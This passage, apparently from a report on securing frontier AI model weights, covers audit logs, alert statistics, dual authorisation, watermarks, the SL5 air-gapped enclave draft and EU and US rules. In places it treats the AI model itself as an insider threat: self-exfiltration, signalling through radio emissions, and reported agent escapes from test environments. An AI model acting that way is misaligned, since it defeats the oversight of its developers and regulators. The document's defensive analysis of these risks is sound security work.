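Suppose Lee later changes "2 TB" to "2 GB" in entry 2. The entry's hash becomes, say, 19fb, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7e90, so anyone who recomputes the chain will see the mismatch. Lee could hide this by recomputing entry 3 as well, which would give it a new hash, perhaps 5b08. The chain would then be consistent, and only someone who had saved the original final hash, c2d5, could detect the change.

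The log system therefore has to send its latest hash somewhere Lee cannot reach, for instance to the separate team every minute. Lee could still alter, undetected, anything written since the last saved hash. Each saved hash protects every entry before it, so this adds almost no overhead even when the log is busy.

A hash chain cannot restore the original entry, so the developer needs a second copy of the log. It also doesn't show that an entry was true when a system wrote it. An intruder who controls the storage system may stop it from recording reads, but the key service would still record that it had unlocked the data key. Comparing the two logs would expose the missing read.

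### Why most alerts are false

Monitoring software has to pick the suspicious reads out of a large number of honest ones. Suppose staff and programs read model assets 100,000 times a day, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of those reads. That makes 100 false alerts a day. If there is one theft that day and the software has a 90% chance of flagging it, the expected share of alerts that are real is about:

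$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 100} \approx 0.9\%$$

With one theft a year, staff would see about 36,500 false alerts, or 100 a day, and at best one real one. At ten minutes each, a day's alerts would take nearly 17 hours to check, enough to occupy two people full time, and they would soon come to expect every alert to be false.

If the developer required stronger signs of theft, it would flag fewer reads but miss more thefts. Ding's uploads averaged about three files a day, which might not look unusual for an engineer. A running total for each person would have been more revealing, because Ding's would have passed 1,000 files within the year.

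Servers are easier to monitor than people. Brown and colleagues point out that an inference server does one predictable job, so even simple inspection of its traffic can reveal anomalies. They also warn that its use of computing resources varies a lot between requests, which could hide a thief's activity.

Giving fewer people permission to read the assets reduces the false alerts directly. Dual authorisation can reduce them further, because the software can look for reads without a matching approval. With invented but plausible rates, the effect would be:

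| Arrangement | Honest reads per day | False-alarm rate | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real on the day of a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Fewer readers | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 47% |
| Fewer readers, with dual authorisation | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

These figures use a 90% chance of flagging a theft throughout, which favours dual authorisation. This rule will not flag a thief who persuades a colleague to approve the read, because the read then has a matching approval.

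If only 20 people can copy the weights, as RAND suggests for SL3, and each does so at most once a day, the developer hardly needs alerts for these copies because someone can check them all by hand. Most of the improvement in the table also comes from having fewer people with read access, not from better software.

### Dual authorisation and delayed release

Dual authorisation is much stronger when the storage system enforces it by refusing any read that doesn't match the file and destination the second person approved. If the system only recorded whether an approval existed, a thief could take the file before anyone questioned it.

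Requiring a second person's approval protects better against theft when the system assigns the approver at random than when the requester chooses. Suppose one employee in a thousand would help with a theft. With random assignment, a thief has a 0.1% chance of getting a willing approver. A thief who can choose among 20 colleagues, and knows them well enough to tell who would help, has a chance of about 2%.

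An honest colleague may be an easier target. The employee who scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had asked for the scan to make it look as if he was working from his office. Someone who will do that as a favour may also approve a request without reading it, especially if it comes from a senior engineer in a hurry. Approvers need time to check requests and the freedom to refuse them without annoying their manager.

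The developer can also delay large transfers. The storage system might wait 24 hours before making any copy over 50 GB and notify the people responsible for the model, who could cancel the copy. RAND proposes a similar delay at SL4 for changes to the code that controls access to weights.

Suppose a day's alerts, 100 false and one real, are waiting in random order when two people start checking them. Checking them all would take more than eight hours, but at the speed of the leaked LLaMA link, a thief could transfer the 2 TB model in about two and a half hours. The checkers would have roughly a 30% chance of reaching the real alert in time. Because the software misses one theft in ten, the overall chance of stopping the theft would be about 27%. Holding the transfer for 24 hours would raise that to 90%, assuming the checkers recognised a theft when they saw it.

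The limit has to apply to each account's total over a longer period, or the thief could send many 40 GB pieces. It also has to be below 125 GB, the size of the example model after the sixteenfold compression described earlier. Replacing a failed group of inference servers cannot wait a day, so the developer could approve the replacement servers as destinations in advance and delay only copies to new destinations.

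### Preventing, detecting and proving

A log prevents theft only if something acts on it before the data leaves, as when the storage system checks for an approval or staff cancel a delayed transfer. A log may also deter some employees who know about it, though Ding uploaded files for almost a year while working at a company that recorded file transfers.

Detection depends on someone checking for suspicious activity in time. Google's monitoring detected the upload of 2 December 2023 within six days but missed the earlier uploads.

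Those earlier records were still useful as evidence. Once Google had a reason to search them, it found uploads going back to May 2022. The FBI then searched the personal account and found more than 1,000 files containing confidential Google information, which corroborated the company's records.

An accurate record can still mislead an investigator about who did something. Google's badge records placed Ding in an American office on three days when he was in China, and only camera footage showed that he was not there. Likewise, a log entry showing that Lee's account read the weights does not prove that Lee did. Requiring a physical security key for each session strengthens the link between account and person, as long as people do not lend their keys.

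Logs are also poor evidence of motive. They could help show which files Ding moved and when, but the espionage charges depended on whether he meant to benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had to rely on other evidence of his intent, such as his presentations and his application to a Chinese talent programme, and the judge found that evidence insufficient.

### The privacy of staff and customers

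Records detailed enough to catch an insider also reveal private details about other employees. Badge times and login addresses can show when people see a doctor, whom they meet and whether they are looking for another job. A manager could use the same records to find an employee who had spoken to a journalist or a regulator. Staff who fear this may stop raising safety concerns, which would be a serious loss at an AI developer.

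False alerts cast suspicion on innocent employees. The 36,500 false alerts a year would average about seven for each of 5,000 employees, but they would probably not be spread evenly. Google automatically restricted network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China and Iran. There are reasons for such a rule, but people with family in those countries will run into it far more often than their colleagues.

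The developer can intrude less on employees by monitoring the assets more closely than the people. To protect the weight file, it needs to know about every read and every large transfer, but it rarely needs the text of an employee's messages. It could replace names with codes in routine reviews and require two people to agree before anyone looks up a name. The team that reads the log should not report to the manager of the employee being monitored.

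Limiting access also reduces the number of people the developer has to monitor. If 160,000 people can open a document, protecting it means monitoring all of them. If only 20 people can copy the weights, they can accept much closer monitoring as a condition of the job. Closely monitoring a few people who have agreed to it seems far easier to justify than lightly monitoring everybody.

Customers' prompts raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Developers need some record of prompts to detect distillation campaigns like those against Claude. But prompts can contain medical histories, legal advice and a company's source code, and some customers will only buy a service if the developer promises not to keep their prompts. A confidential computing system that hides prompts from the developer would also hide them from its monitoring staff.

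Stored answers are also worth stealing, because a thief could use them as a ready-made dataset for distillation. The larger service in the previous section produces a trillion tokens a day, about 4 TB of text, so a complete log would be larger than the example model's weights after half a day.

Looking at one account at a time may reveal nothing. Brown and colleagues model a theft in which the attacker controls up to 200,000 customer accounts and hides data in about a tenth of the output. If each account received ten pages of text a day, it would look like an ordinary customer's, but the thief would collect about 600 MB a day across all the accounts and need around 208 days to get the 125 GB copy of the example model.

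The developer can catch hidden data by recomputing answers, as described in the previous section, but must keep both the prompt and the answer until the check is done. A small random sample, deleted after the check, would be enough. To detect distillation, it could keep account details and token counts for months but the text for only a few days, or store a score from an automatic check instead of the text. Shorter storage makes it harder to investigate a campaign discovered later, and there is no obvious way to avoid this.

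### Forensic watermarks

Once a copy of the weights leaves the developer's systems, the audit log no longer tracks it. A forensic watermark, a hidden mark that differs in each copy, lets the developer work out which copy leaked. The leaked Mistral model carried a watermark.

Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit mark, enough to encode when the copy was made and in which data centre or on which server. They added an error-correcting code, which uses spare bits to repair small errors in the message, and spread the result over randomly chosen weights in one layer of the model.

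The idea is easiest to see with a single bit $b$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, spread over $R$ weights. The developer gives each chosen weight $w_j$ a secret sign $s_j$, also $+1$ or $-1$, and changes it slightly:

$$w'_j = w_j + \gamma\, b\, s_j, \qquad \gamma = \frac{6\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, a measure of how widely they vary, and $\gamma$ is the size of change that Brown and colleagues chose. With 10,000 weights, each one moves by only 6% of $\sigma$. To read the bit, the developer multiplies each weight by its secret sign and adds the results:

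$$\sum_j s_j w'_j = \sum_j s_j w_j + 6\sigma\sqrt{R}\; b$$

The original weights mostly cancel, leaving a random remainder of about $\sigma\sqrt{R}$. The mark contributes six times as much, so its sign gives the bit. Someone who does not know the positions and signs sees only small changes among a great many numbers.

Computing the mark took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU, once the weights and a sample of data were in memory. At that speed, a developer could mark every copy it loads onto a group of servers, although a layer of the example model would be larger and take longer. Each marked copy would have its own hash, so the developer would need a list of valid hashes instead of one.

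Fine-tuning changes the weights and could corrupt the mark. To reduce this risk, the researchers calculated the direction in which training on a sample of text would push the layer's weights, and removed any part of the mark that lay along that direction. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

That is a light test, because the same researchers trained on more than 800 times as many tokens, a billion, to restore the small model they had compressed sixteenfold. They do not report whether a watermark survives compression and retraining, which a thief might use to get past an egress limit. Spreading the mark over many weights should help it survive rounding, but that needs testing.

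Brown and colleagues also did not test attempts to remove the mark. A thief with two marked copies could subtract one from the other to find many of the altered weights, because the copies would be identical except where their marks differed. Restricting how many copies each person can access is therefore important for protecting the watermarks as well as for preventing theft.

Even so, the researchers preferred watermarks to the two other defences they tried. Extra training to make a model harder to compress increased the difficulty by only 3–10%. They also tried changing the weights at intervals so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. This didn't affect the model's answers, but a thief could undo much of the change with a standard calculation.

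A watermark can identify the server and time a copy of the weights came from, and the audit log can then show which accounts had access to that copy. But the developer has to examine the stolen weights to read the watermark. The developer can do this when someone posts them publicly, as happened with LLaMA and the Mistral model, but not when a government or company runs the stolen model in secret.

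## The SL5 draft standard: isolating the machines that hold weights

Logs and watermarks can help a developer trace a stolen model but not recover it. To protect against the strongest attackers, a developer may have to keep its weights on machines with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of a standard for disconnected systems.

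### Who wrote it, and for whom

Members of the SL5 Task Force wrote the draft. The task force began work in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The writers drew on about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI labs, government and data-centre companies. They thank security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, but note that these people do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

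The draft assumes the strongest attacker RAND describes, a state operation with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for a lab close to fully automating AI research. The authors expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. They also treat the model as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out, but they leave specific defences against that to a later version.

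The aim is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Even this schedule may be too slow. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that on the default path, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

Like RAND's 2026 standard for SL3, the draft builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls. An online edition by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), updated on 4 June, is still version 0.1, and no later version seems to have appeared.

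### Enclaves inside a disconnected network

The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 network, links a developer's offices and data centres but is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to anything else. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which hold the only machines that can read the protected weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.

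| Area | What happens there | What code may run | How data gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Staff and software screen data from outside | Screening tools | Into the SL5 network, once it passes |
| SL5 network | Researchers write code, and AI models run experiments | Unreviewed code, on confined machines | To other SL5 sites, over encrypted links |
| Weight enclave | The protected model trains, runs and undergoes study | Only tested and signed code | Through a hardware cap, or on encrypted drives |

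In the five-zone layout described earlier, training, storage and inference each had their own zone. The SL5 draft puts them in one enclave because they all need the weights, and the main boundary separates them from the people who write code. The SL5 network also has nothing like the package proxy that let OpenAI's agents out, because nothing on the network can contact the internet.

Everything from outside goes through the staging area first. Software looks for poisoned training data and instructions meant to hijack a model, and people review what it flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. An attacker could therefore still introduce something harmful, but would have much more trouble stealing the weights.

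Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the rate at which data can leave. The SL5 draft standard calls for a cap low enough that a thief could not remove the model in a useful time, even if nobody noticed. It gives no figure, because the right one depends on the attacker and the size of the model. For comparison, RAND's SL4 limit would allow about 274 MB a day to leave for the example model. The method works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it, and the draft says a developer needs other controls if it isn't.

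Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. The second device encrypts the first device's output, so a flaw in one still leaves the data unreadable to an eavesdropper. If each device had a 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. Two devices from the same supplier would probably share their flaws, so the second would add little protection. Even with different suppliers, the flaws may not be fully independent, since both suppliers might buy a part from the same company.

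The building rules come from US intelligence agencies, which use them for rooms that hold secret information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned inside.

Inside an enclave, the racks also need metal shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Computers give off faint signals that can reveal what they are processing, and a state may have equipment to read them. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model could conceivably vary these signals to communicate with someone outside.

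### One research job and one answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether extra training on a new set of maths problems would improve the example model. Under the draft, the job would go roughly like this:

1. The maths problems arrive in the staging area and enter the SL5 network after screening.
2. The researcher writes the training code at a wired terminal in a secured building, and tries it on a small, less sensitive model.
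3. Reviewers test the finished code and sign it cryptographically.
4. Two people approve the run on the protected weights. At least one of them is a weight custodian, a role with the highest level of vetting.
5. Inside the enclave, each accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) checks the signature before running the code. The accelerators confirm each other's identity and encrypt everything they send to one another.
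6. The job produces a new 2 TB version of the model, which stays in the enclave. A few megabytes of scores and graphs go back to the researcher through the cap.

If a second enclave needs the new version, staff have to carry it there on an encrypted drive.

Each accelerator also protects the weights from its host, the computer it is plugged into. The weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the weights, runs the computation, and encrypts any results before restoring the host's access. An intruder who controls the host should see only encrypted data.

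The researcher would notice the third step most, because the draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave. Nobody can fix a typo halfway through a run, and a correction requires another round of testing and signing.

Now suppose the researcher asks the model to plan the next experiment, and it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a 1,000-token plan. At 4 bytes per token, the full response is 204 KB and the plan alone is 4 KB. Under a cap of 274 MB a day, the enclave could send out about 1,300 full responses or 68,000 plans.

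Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest removing the reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave. They also suggest summarising results inside the enclave, or letting the protected model send out only a broad plan, which weaker models on the SL5 network would carry out. A researcher at another site would receive the plan through the two encryption devices.

Removing the reasoning makes it harder to monitor. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has been expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. A lab that wanted to do the same would have to run the monitoring software inside the enclave, and staff outside could see only short extracts.

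### Why the design doesn't suit a public service

Customers can't reach a model in one of these enclaves because the SL5 network has no connection that could carry their requests. A lab could have staff carry questions in and answers out, but that wouldn't be practical for a commercial chatbot. The lab could instead sell access to a weaker model on ordinary servers and keep its strongest model for its own research.

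For models that serve users, RAND proposed the tamper-resistant device described earlier, but nobody seems to have built one for large models yet. The July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* still lists such a device as something to develop and ranks it eighth in importance.

Until that device exists, a lab has to choose, for each model, between keeping it under SL5 and selling access to it. If the lab uses a model internally for six months and then sells access, it has to put copies of the weights on servers that customers can reach. A thief will go after those copies, so SL5 would have protected the weights for only six months.

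### The costs and the open questions

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much the design would cost or how much it would slow research. They describe several requirements as a big departure from current practice. Anthropic's prototypes of isolated networks may eventually provide some measurements of the delay.

**Training across sites.** Developers increasingly want to train one model in several data centres at once. The sites have to exchange gradients, which show how each weight should change. At two bytes per number, a full set of gradients for the example model is as large as the model itself. Sending 2 TB out of an enclave would take 20 years under RAND's SL4 limit. The SL5 draft standard makes only one suggestion, which it calls speculative: a form of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day on physical drives. Its authors would consider other options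 if someone showed that long-distance links are safe from a state, but they don't know whether even several encryption devices in a row would be enough.

**Vetting staff.** The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and people at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. The lab repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People in the more sensitive jobs have to report foreign contacts and travel, and some face restrictions after they leave.

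A company vetting its staff can search only the records it may legally see. The SL5 draft standard says private vetting probably can't keep out a spy whom a capable state has prepared for years, and that labs may need the government's help. It also leaves open how to vet people who aren't US citizens, and how closely a lab may monitor its staff under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

The rules for entering the buildings could cause more trouble than the SL5 draft standard acknowledges. Every terminal on the SL5 network has to be in a secured area, where at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Only people with the highest clearance may be there without an escort, and only they can act as escorts. A lab with 500 researchers would need to either give most of them a clearance meant for weight custodians, which undermines the idea of a small trusted group, or hire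 many escorts, which sounds unpleasant for everyone involved.

**Chips.** Today's accelerators don't meet the draft's requirements. An accelerator must isolate its own memory without the help that Nvidia's Blackwell needs from the CPU, and it must resist physical tampering, perhaps by erasing its secrets when it detects an attack. Chip designers have to include these features before a design goes to the factory, so labs need to ask for them years ahead. The June edition of the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

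Even if a chip runs only signed code, an attacker may combine harmless operations into a harmful sequence. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is for the chip's firmware to accept operations only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. The other is to merge many small operations into a few larger programs, then verify that these cannot leak data separately or together. Labs could merge operations without a chip maker's help, although this might make their software more complicated. Both solutions may work poorly for research into a model's internals, where people constantly want to try new operations.

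The draft lets a lab's own chief security officer or site manager certify its buildings. The authors ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It probably gives little, because that person works for a company that may have spent heavily on the building and wants to start using it.

### Whether it is worth doing

Some of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study thought SL3 was enough against every attacker. If they are right, a lab could get all the protection it needs by following RAND's 2026 SL3 standard, and most of the effort on SL5 would be wasted.

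This is hard to believe given the severe breaches RAND cites at US intelligence agencies and in Iran's nuclear programme, which had all invested heavily in security. RAND's 38 attack vectors also include ways to reach air-gapped networks, so isolation doesn't guarantee security either.

That second point supports the experts at the other extreme, who thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states. They may be right, but strong security could still be worth having because states can't give every target top priority. By RAND's definitions, the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A lab is much safer if only a top-priority operation could steal from it. But this argument supports stopping at SL4 as much as going on to SL5.

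In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on RAND's study, calls for a national effort to reach SL5 and warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If so, criminals may soon be able to do what only intelligence agencies can do now, and a lab that prepares only for today's criminals will fall behind.

Labs may have more urgent work to do before SL5. In December 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a *Financial Times* report that placed both companies at or just below SL3. The *Financial Times* relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the claim. If it is accurate, both labs are still finishing SL3, a level where RAND's experts disagreed only about the details.

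A different objection is that secrecy gains very little time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests, and most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. On these figures, a government that wants the example model could wait half a year and download something about as good. It seems odd to rebuild data centres and put researchers in windowless rooms to delay that government by a few months.

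The reply is that the most capable systems matter most in their first months. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends extending that lead, partly to gain time to manage the risks of automated AI research. A thief who took the best model's weights could wipe out much of the lead. Even a thief who spent two years breaking in could take whichever model the lab had just finished.

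The value of a few months also depends on what the model can do. If a stolen model doubled the speed of the thief's AI research, four months with it would produce eight months of progress, and the thief could use the results to go faster still. But the thief would need enough computing power to use the model this way, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has about 16 times as much computing power as China.

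The gap of four to six and a half months may also underestimate how long competitors would take to match a model that never leaves an enclave. Competitors can query today's best models and train on the answers, as Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of doing, but they couldn't do that with a model they had no access to.

The objection therefore seems strong for a model that goes on sale soon after training, because SL5 would protect it only briefly and at great expense. The objection is much weaker for a model that a lab keeps to itself and uses to automate research, the case the draft was written for. Nobody knows when the first such model will arrive, and the necessary buildings and chips take years to produce. A lab could reasonably start now by asking chip makers for the missing features and planning new data centres with room for enclaves. That should cost far less than moving all its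 researchers behind an air gap today.

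## The European Union's code of practice: weight security as a legal duty

RAND's levels and the SL5 draft are voluntary. In the European Union, however, weight security has been a legal duty since 2 August 2025 for companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires these companies to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

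The article doesn't define "adequate". *Recital 115*, one of the Act's explanatory passages (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), adds that the protection should cover the model's entire lifecycle, if appropriate.

The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training data. If the example model trained once on 10 TB of text, about 2.5 trillion tokens, and used all its parameters for every token, it would be over the threshold:

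$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 2.5 \times 10^{12} = 1.5 \times 10^{25}$$

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice that turns such duties into specific measures. It published the code in July 2025. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* calls the code an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may also comply in other ways.

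OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were also among the signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### What the code requires for weights

The full text of that chapter is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its main measures for weights are:

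| Subject | Measures |
|---|---|
| Stored weights | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, in storage and in transit |
| Keys | Storage on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip inside a computer |
| Weights in use | Decryption only into memory that loses its contents without power, and confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Copies | An internal registry of every device and location where weights are stored |
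| Access monitoring | Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and intrusion detection on all networks and devices |
| Interfaces | Access only for approved people and software, rechecked at least every six months; security reviews of the software; limits on output |
| Insiders | Background checks, training in recognising threats, and periodic tests of staff integrity |
| Outside testing | Independent reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate, frequent red-teaming, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws |

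The list leaves out some controls that mattered in earlier cases. It doesn't require developers to log every read of the weights in a form staff cannot alter, or to get a second person's approval before copying them. It requires zero trust and a separate guest network, but not separate zones for training, storage and inference. It also gives no figure for the output limit, so a developer could set one too loose to delay a thief and still say it limits output.

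Training data gets much less attention than weights. The general rules on passwords, software updates and network access help protect it, but the only measure specific to training data is checking it for tampering.

A company that signs the code can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The developer of the example model could, for instance, keep its key-encryption key in a central key service backed by a hardware security module, instead of on a TPM in each server. This protects the key at least as well, but the developer would have to explain why in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. This flexibility is sensible because a fixed list of products would soon be out of date, but it requires someone at the AI Office who can judge whether a substitute is good enough.

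### Which attackers count

Each company that signs the code must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its measures should stop. These must include outside attackers who are not working for a state. The code describes them as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They start with extensive equipment for cyberattacks but no access to the target. They are similar to the organised criminals that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

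The goal must also cover insiders. The code's definition includes senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that try to copy themselves out, as well as accidental leaks. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard is hard to reconcile with this definition, though Anthropic may have set itself a broader goal under the code.

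The code requires a company to defend against foreign intelligence agencies only if they count as "other expected threat actors". The company decides which actors to expect, taking into account what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. A company that left these agencies out would have far fewer defenses to build. The AI Office can question that choice, but the code sets no fixed level of security for it to enforce.

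### When the weights are public

The security measures apply to a model until its weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. The measures are meant to limit risks to society, and stealing a weaker model adds little to what anyone can already download. The owner of an exempt model may still have good commercial reasons to protect it.

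If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated, this exemption might free the developer of the example model from the code's security measures less than a year after release. The code doesn't explain how to compare two models that are good at different things. It would be odd to exempt a closed model that is worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing viruses.

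If a thief posts the example model on a public site, its weights are arguably "publicly available for download", even though the developer never released them. Weaker models from other companies might then become exempt too. The drafters probably had deliberate releases in mind, but the wording isn't limited to them.

### What companies have to report

The AI Office gets much more detail than the public. By the time a company puts a model on the market, it normally has to send the office a report that describes its Security Goal, all its security measures and how they meet that goal. The company also has to explain how far the measures follow standards or guidance, such as RAND's 2024 study, which the code names as an example. It can redact this report only where national security law requires it. For its most capable models, it usually has to send an update at least every six months.

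The public gets a summary at most. The company may remove anything that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The code also treats theft as a serious incident. If someone steals the weights, the company must send a first report within five days of becoming aware of it. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. "Exfiltration" in the code includes unauthorised access to the weights in secure storage, so a company cannot delay reporting until it has proved that the weights left its systems.

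The rule's weakness is that the five days start only when a company "becomes aware" of a theft. Google found Linwei Ding's first upload 19 months after he made it. A company with poor logs could comply with the rule and still report a theft years late.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining companies, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

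The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten of the companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety and about 20 got questions about copyright.

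The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring of how people use them. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, an obvious question after the summer's incidents. Public accounts of the requests focus on models escaping and contain little about how the companies protect the weights from theft.

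OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. On 9 November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

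In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No fine or finding against either company had been reported by then.

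The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply. It exempts research, and some lawyers say the exemption covers models under test. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

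This dispute matters for weight security because a lab's most valuable weights are often those of a model it hasn't released. The code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development, but it can't apply where the Act doesn't. Suppose a lab never sells the example model and uses it only to automate its own research, which is the case the SL5 draft was written for. On the official's reading, the duty to protect the weights might begin only when something got out of the lab and affected the EU market, which would be too late to prevent a theft.

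The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counted 40 people working on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Even if all 36 evaluators only checked the ten or so companies with the most advanced models, each company would have fewer than four evaluators, and they also have to assess risks such as biological weapons.

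### American state laws and a withdrawn federal rule

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, including by insiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, but a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

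SB 53 is weaker than the European code on reporting theft. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a thief took all 2 TB of the example model and nobody was hurt as a result, the developer would not have to tell California unless the theft met another of the law's definitions.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The audits are potentially the most important difference between the three laws, because an auditor can check whether a published description is true.

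At federal level, the Commerce Department issued an export rule in January 2025 that would have come closer to a binding security standard. It required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, and set security conditions for storing them in data centres abroad. Like the European code, it exempted published weights. In May 2025, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply.

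### What a regulator can check

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that four things matter: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. By this measure, the EU has detailed requirements and large penalties, but its capacity and means of verification look weak.

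A regulator could rely on a written description, an inspection or a staged attack. For the example model, each would reveal different things:

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published description | The developer says that it encrypts the weights and registers every copy | Whether this is true |
| Auditor's inspection | Encryption is on, approvals exist, and the copies the auditor examines match the registry | A forgotten copy, or a flaw nobody thought to look for |
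| Staged attack | Whether a particular team could get the weights out in the time it had | Attackers with more time or skill, and changes after the test |

Microsoft's exposed storage account shows why a description of security measures is not enough. Microsoft could truthfully have written that it encrypted every file, and an auditor who checked only the encryption settings would have passed the account. Asking for a list of everyone with access might have revealed that Microsoft didn't have one.

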